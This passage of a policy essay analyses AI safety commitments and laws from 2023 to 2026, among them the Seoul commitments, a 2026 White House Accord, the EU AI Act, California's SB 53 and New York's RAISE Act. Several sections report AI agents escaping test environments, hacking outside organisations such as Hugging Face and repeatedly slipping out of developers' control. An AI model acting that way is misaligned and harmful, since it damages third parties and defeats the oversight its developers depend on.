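Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every type of risk on the White House list, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

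Protecting weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored nothing, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored nothing and none of the other five got full marks.)

A company could score low without breaking its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to disclose how. A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison with what the companies would have done otherwise. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

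The scoring also showed how vague the commitments were. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. Random answers would have matched on roughly half. The researchers had studied the text closely and still disagreed too often for a binding norm. They attributed this partly to the wording and partly to uneven documentation. It is unclear, for instance, what would count as enough "advancing privacy".

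Journalists at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the answers, the companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarks for AI-generated content, but there was less evidence that they were sharing information or reporting publicly.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese company Zhipu among the signatories. The other three of the sixteen initial signatories were Inflection, Meta and xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for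 the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. Each would also define a threshold for "intolerable" risk and not develop or deploy a model that exceeded it, according to a copy of the British announcement on Longterm Wiki. This commitment was closer to a rule about when not to release a model than anything in the 2020–2022 proposals, and it applied to publishing weights as well as selling access.

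Each company would set its own threshold for holding back a model and judge its own models against it. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting the threshold above anything it expected to build. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but they cannot tell whether it would hold back a finished model until it has one that exceeds the threshold. Even then, they might have to trust the company's account of its test results.

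At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Only six months had passed, and some of the three may not have had a new model ready, but the government had no way to compel them to provide access.

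### The 2026 Accord

Trump and six companies signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects its wording to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission.

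Each company promised four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
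4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor is an advance on the joint best practices of 2022. But the auditor assesses the company's controls and does not decide whether a particular model is safe to release. If the auditor finds a serious fault the day before a launch, only the company can postpone the launch. The four layers also include no separate rule for publishing a model's weights, which would put the model beyond such monitoring.

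The Accord had no timetable when it was signed. It gained deadlines on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have what the White House called "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

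Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also write its own minimum standards. In January, anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but not whether the auditor had enough access to find problems.

Even full compliance might not show that the Accord had changed much. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

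The US government has asked for something closer to a release norm. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages but does not require developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

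### What a government adds

Governments have been much better than companies or universities at getting rivals to sign the same document. The 2023 signatures were partly due to ChatGPT, which had made AI a political issue. But the Accord also brought together Meta, which had long favoured open release, and Anthropic, which wanted the industry to slow down, as well as Elon Musk and OpenAI.

A government can convene companies without writing the terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the Accord, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The president's signature doesn't remove the conflict of interest when one of the companies writes the terms, as in 2022.

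Governments can also keep following up on a commitment. The 2022 statement had no follow-up, whereas the task force got the Accord's signatories to accept dates within ten weeks. A promise to a president also attracts more attention from reporters and researchers, so breaking it is more embarrassing.

The Accord may somewhat reduce the antitrust risk of the regular meetings at which its signatories agreed to update safety standards. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Andrew Ferguson was one of the two officials Trump chose to lead the task force. Ferguson had called the labs' request for an antitrust exemption suspicious two weeks before the signing, but as chair of the FTC he would find it awkward to bring a case over meetings he had attended himself. Trump's signature cannot suspend the Sherman Act, however, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as four subscribers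 had done eleven days before the signing. Any reduction in risk probably applies to discussing audits and standards, and not to an agreement to delay releases.

A credible threat of legislation gives companies another reason to keep voluntary promises. In 2023 the White House promised "decisive action to keep Americans safe" alongside the commitments. In 2026, hours before the signing of the Accord, Trump said the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. He called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that broke it would have had little reason to expect his administration to respond with legislation.

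None of this creates a penalty. Microsoft and Amazon sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord, which broke no rule. All six signatories are American, so the Accord does not apply to foreign developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek.

Even when a company deals with a government, the public may be unable to check the result. If the company's evidence and the government's criteria are both secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the company or the government has done its job. In September 2026 a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules.

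### A step towards law or a substitute for it?

Supporters can argue that voluntary commitments make it easier to pass laws later. Companies try out different methods, legislators see which ones work, and a company that already hires auditors has less reason to oppose a law requiring them. It may want such a law, so that its competitors have to pay for auditors too. The 2023 commitments were explicitly temporary. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

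The Seoul commitments offer the best support for this view, because California later passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The commitments gave legislators a working example to copy, though this does not prove that legislators needed the voluntary version first.

The opposing view is that a voluntary promise lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In Washington, three years after companies had made voluntary commitments meant to apply until regulations arrived, Congress was still considering what to do and the president was collecting new promises. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump,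 treated the Accord as if it had achieved its goal. The task force that oversees it is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The Accord's origins also fit this view. According to Stan, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. There is no evidence that they meant to prevent a bill, but a company that wanted to do so would have good reason to talk to the Speaker, who has a great deal of control over which bills reach a vote.

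The Accord could have delayed a law, though, only if someone had been about to pass one. Trump opposed new restrictions before he signed it and would probably have opposed them without it. The same commitments can lead to law or substitute for it, depending on what the government receiving them wants. The 2023 and Seoul commitments went to governments that were at least open to regulation, and some of their contents ended up in law. The Accord looks more like a substitute for now, because Trump had just ruled out restrictions when he signed it.

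The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the last of the Accord's deadlines. If some companies have missed those deadlines, the administration will have to decide whether a "morally binding" accord was enough.

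## Laws that place duties on model developers

Companies that break the White House Accord face no penalty, but the largest developers now also have legal duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the proposals of 2020–2022, all three laws specify which developers must comply and let a public authority punish violations.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
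|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Duties before or at release | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Similar to California's |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
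| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Information requests and an investigation; no known fine | No known fine under SB 53 | Not yet possible |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Anyone who offers one in the EU, even for free, must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models.

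According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of these more advanced models, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Training GPT-3 took roughly a thirtieth of the computation set by this threshold and a three-hundredth of that set by California's. The strictest rules now in force would therefore not have applied to GPT-3, OPT-175B or BLOOM.

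The Act states these duties in general terms. A code of practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for measuring and limiting risk, judges before releasing a model whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report.

Developers that decline to sign the code must still meet the Act's duties some other way, as Meta had to after announcing in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that ignored the joint best practices of 2022 did not have to meet their terms another way.

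The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict sales of a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

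Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for documents. A developer that does not respond, or gives misleading answers, can be fined for that alone. Researchers checking compliance with the 2023 White House commitments had no power to compel answers.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. When asked about this on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By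 mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outsiders (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It does not appear to have fined either company or ordered a model off the market.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers dispute whether it applies, because the agents escaped while the companies were still testing them (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act is organised around putting products on the market, which makes it hard to apply to harm that happens before release. The AI Office also has few people to investigate, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

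### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to assess a model before deploying it, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

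If a model caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous and regulated large ones regardless of how people used them. He then commissioned a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

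SB 53 does little to address Newsom's first objection, since it also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duties changed much more than the scope. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require audits, and those omissions probably mattered more to its success than any change in scope.

Legislators weakened the bill further during debate to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

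The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires every developer above the computing threshold to publish a short report before it deploys a new model or at the same time. The report covers such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with revenue above $500 million have three further duties that bear on release:

- They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must comply with it.
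- Their report on each model must summarise the risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using their models internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer that had the same worries about its model as OpenAI had about GPT-2 could publish it today without mentioning them and still comply.

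The duty to comply with the framework goes further than the promises companies made in Seoul. A company still sets its own threshold for dangerous capabilities, but it now breaks the law if it ignores the procedure it has published. It can still change that procedure, and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. The statute therefore seems to let a company loosen its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The company would still have to publish its report on the model by the release, so outsiders might notice the change sooner.

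Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day, so the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the advantage of releasing a model before a competitor. Several violations would cost more, and a company might fear the publicity of a state lawsuit more than the payment. SB 53 also requires developers below the revenue threshold to publish the short report and disclose critical incidents, but it sets no fine if they fail to.

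### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of obstructing the state's investigation. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

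SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because California's unfair competition law allows the state to sue over breaches of other laws. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies also resemble what SB 53 prohibits. But if California can bring such a case under general law, it did not need an AI statute to punish a reckless developer.

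Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these episodes. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, may apply to some of the episodes if they materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators had deliberately narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

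### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had signed the first version on condition that it be changed. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

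The amended act closely tracks SB 53, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The original version would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version adopts California's revenue test. The June 2025 bill also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments seem to have removed that ban, so both states considered limiting releases but settled for requiring disclosure.

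New York went further than California in one respect. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer its act, according to Davis Polk, and the department can write detailed rules. California's legislators had removed the attorney general's power to change which developers their bill covered. A specialised office can update requirements as models change, without waiting for another statute. When Hochul first signed the act, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not bind anyone until January.

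### What a developer must do before release

The three laws require documentation, risk assessment, published plans and incident reports, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion has trained a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to post the weights online in December 2026. It must already have notified the European Commission, and it must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks before offering it in the EU. California requires a published framework and a report on the model by the time of release, while New York does not yet require anything.

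The company can then post the weights the same day, without waiting for an official's reply or passing a test set by someone else. None of these laws makes models queue at what David Sacks called "a DMV for AI." The company could be fined up to $300 million for neglecting the EU's duties, compared with $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

The European Commission comes closest to having a veto. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. But developers can release a model unless the Commission acts, whereas a drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it. China's rules are closer to a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to undergo a security assessment and register with the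 authorities.

A ban on unreasonable risk, as in SB 1047, would not have required a licence either. The developer would have first judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have taken the developer to court. This duty is considerably stronger than a duty to describe risks. Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, a developer can publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway. SB 53 sets no limit on risk, though the developer's own framework might forbid the release and the EU might intervene.

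### Reversals in Washington

The United States had a national reporting duty for less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need approval to release the model.

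In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress does not have to vote on an executive order, so a president can easily use one to create a duty, and the next president can easily remove it.

State laws are harder to remove. Congress can override them, and a court can strike them down, but a president cannot repeal them by order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take a ten-year ban on state AI regulation out of a budget bill. The administration has since tried several other routes, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026):

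- In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a task force in the Justice Department with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that a state law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

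None of these has changed the duties in SB 53 or RAISE. But pressure can weaken a state law without a court ruling, as it did in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI act, which covered the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Two years of company lobbying against the original act may also have contributed.

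A bill in Congress is the more serious threat to SB 53. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and RAISE consist largely of rules on transparency and incident reporting.

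On 19 November Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and that states be allowed to keep stricter rules. That version is more likely to advance in the House once Democrats take control in January, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature. For now, no act of Congress overrides the state laws.

### How the laws treat open weights

The AI Act partly exempts open models. Developers do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence limited to non-commercial use does not meet the licence condition, so Meta's OPT models would not have qualified.

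The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a model above the threshold has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. This is close to the narrow rule that EleutherAI might have accepted, but the EU's threshold is much lower than EleutherAI would probably have chosen, and the developer, not an outsider, carries out the assessment.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for "modification" or "copying", which covers a public download. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that let outside researchers test its model, as the Stanford review board was supposed to encourage, would therefore not have to publish a report first. Under SB 53, gated access for evaluation is easier than open release only because it doesn't require that report.

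The federal government considered restricting open weights and decided against it. Biden's order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study the question. In July 2024 the agency advised against restrictions for the time being, because it lacked enough evidence either to justify them or to rule them out permanently. It recommended collecting evidence on risks, testing it against agreed indicators and staying ready to act. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged companies to publish open models.

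For open weights, the timing of a legal duty matters more than the size of the fine. An order to withdraw a model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, so useful protection has to come before release. For this purpose, the EU's duty to reduce risks is stronger than California's duty to describe them.

Computing thresholds can also miss capable open models. DeepSeek's open-weight model V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission could still have designated V3 as a systemic risk on other grounds. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year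 from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Did lawmakers learn from the earlier failure?

A law passed after a voluntary norm fails may have nothing to do with that failure. The best evidence that lawmakers learned from it would be a document in which they cite the failure and explain what they are doing differently. California's SB 53 contains something like this. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

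The experience it cites is recent, since safety frameworks spread after 2023, partly through the Seoul commitments. None of the four proposals of 2020–2022 had asked for such a framework. The committee that analysed SB 53 similarly complained that model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, varied so widely in detail that some models could seem safer than others merely because of how their developers had described them.

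Comparable evidence exists for SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a June 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees said that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The employees did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough. The committee presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations. Lawmakers were learning from people who had worked under voluntary governance, though again the letter was about leading companies in general, not release norms.

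*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had made the general argument a year earlier. It called self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to set standards and ensure that companies complied. The co-authors included Jess Whittlestone, who had written about publication norms in 2019, and Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who had written about competition between labs that same year. *Frontier AI Regulation* also discussed licensing, which none of the three laws adopted.

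Direct references to the earlier proposals are much harder to find. The committee lists SB 1047, the AI Act and the working group's report as the inspirations for SB 53. The report cites the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, to show the danger of leaving disclosure to companies. Lawmakers can learn from such examples that companies conceal risks, even if they have never heard of the NeurIPS impact statement.

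Several features of the laws have simpler explanations. The power to withdraw or recall a product comes from ordinary European product law. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU governments began discussing such rules before ChatGPT was released, but negotiators added the systemic-risk tier in 2023, after ChatGPT had made these models a political priority. Biden's reporting duty disappeared because of an election. SB 53's fines are modest because of a veto and a year of bargaining, and New York's amendments mostly follow California's choices.

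Rishi Bommasani, who had proposed the Stanford review board with Liang in 2022, was a lead author of the working group's report, and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, was one of the group's three leaders. Bommasani was also a vice-chair of a group that drafted the EU's code of practice, as was Anderljung. The report's advice to focus on marginal risk also appears in SB 53, which does not count dangerous information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

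People who had worked on voluntary norms therefore helped shape the binding rules, and they probably drew on what they had learned. But neither SB 53 nor the AI Act created anything like the Stanford board.
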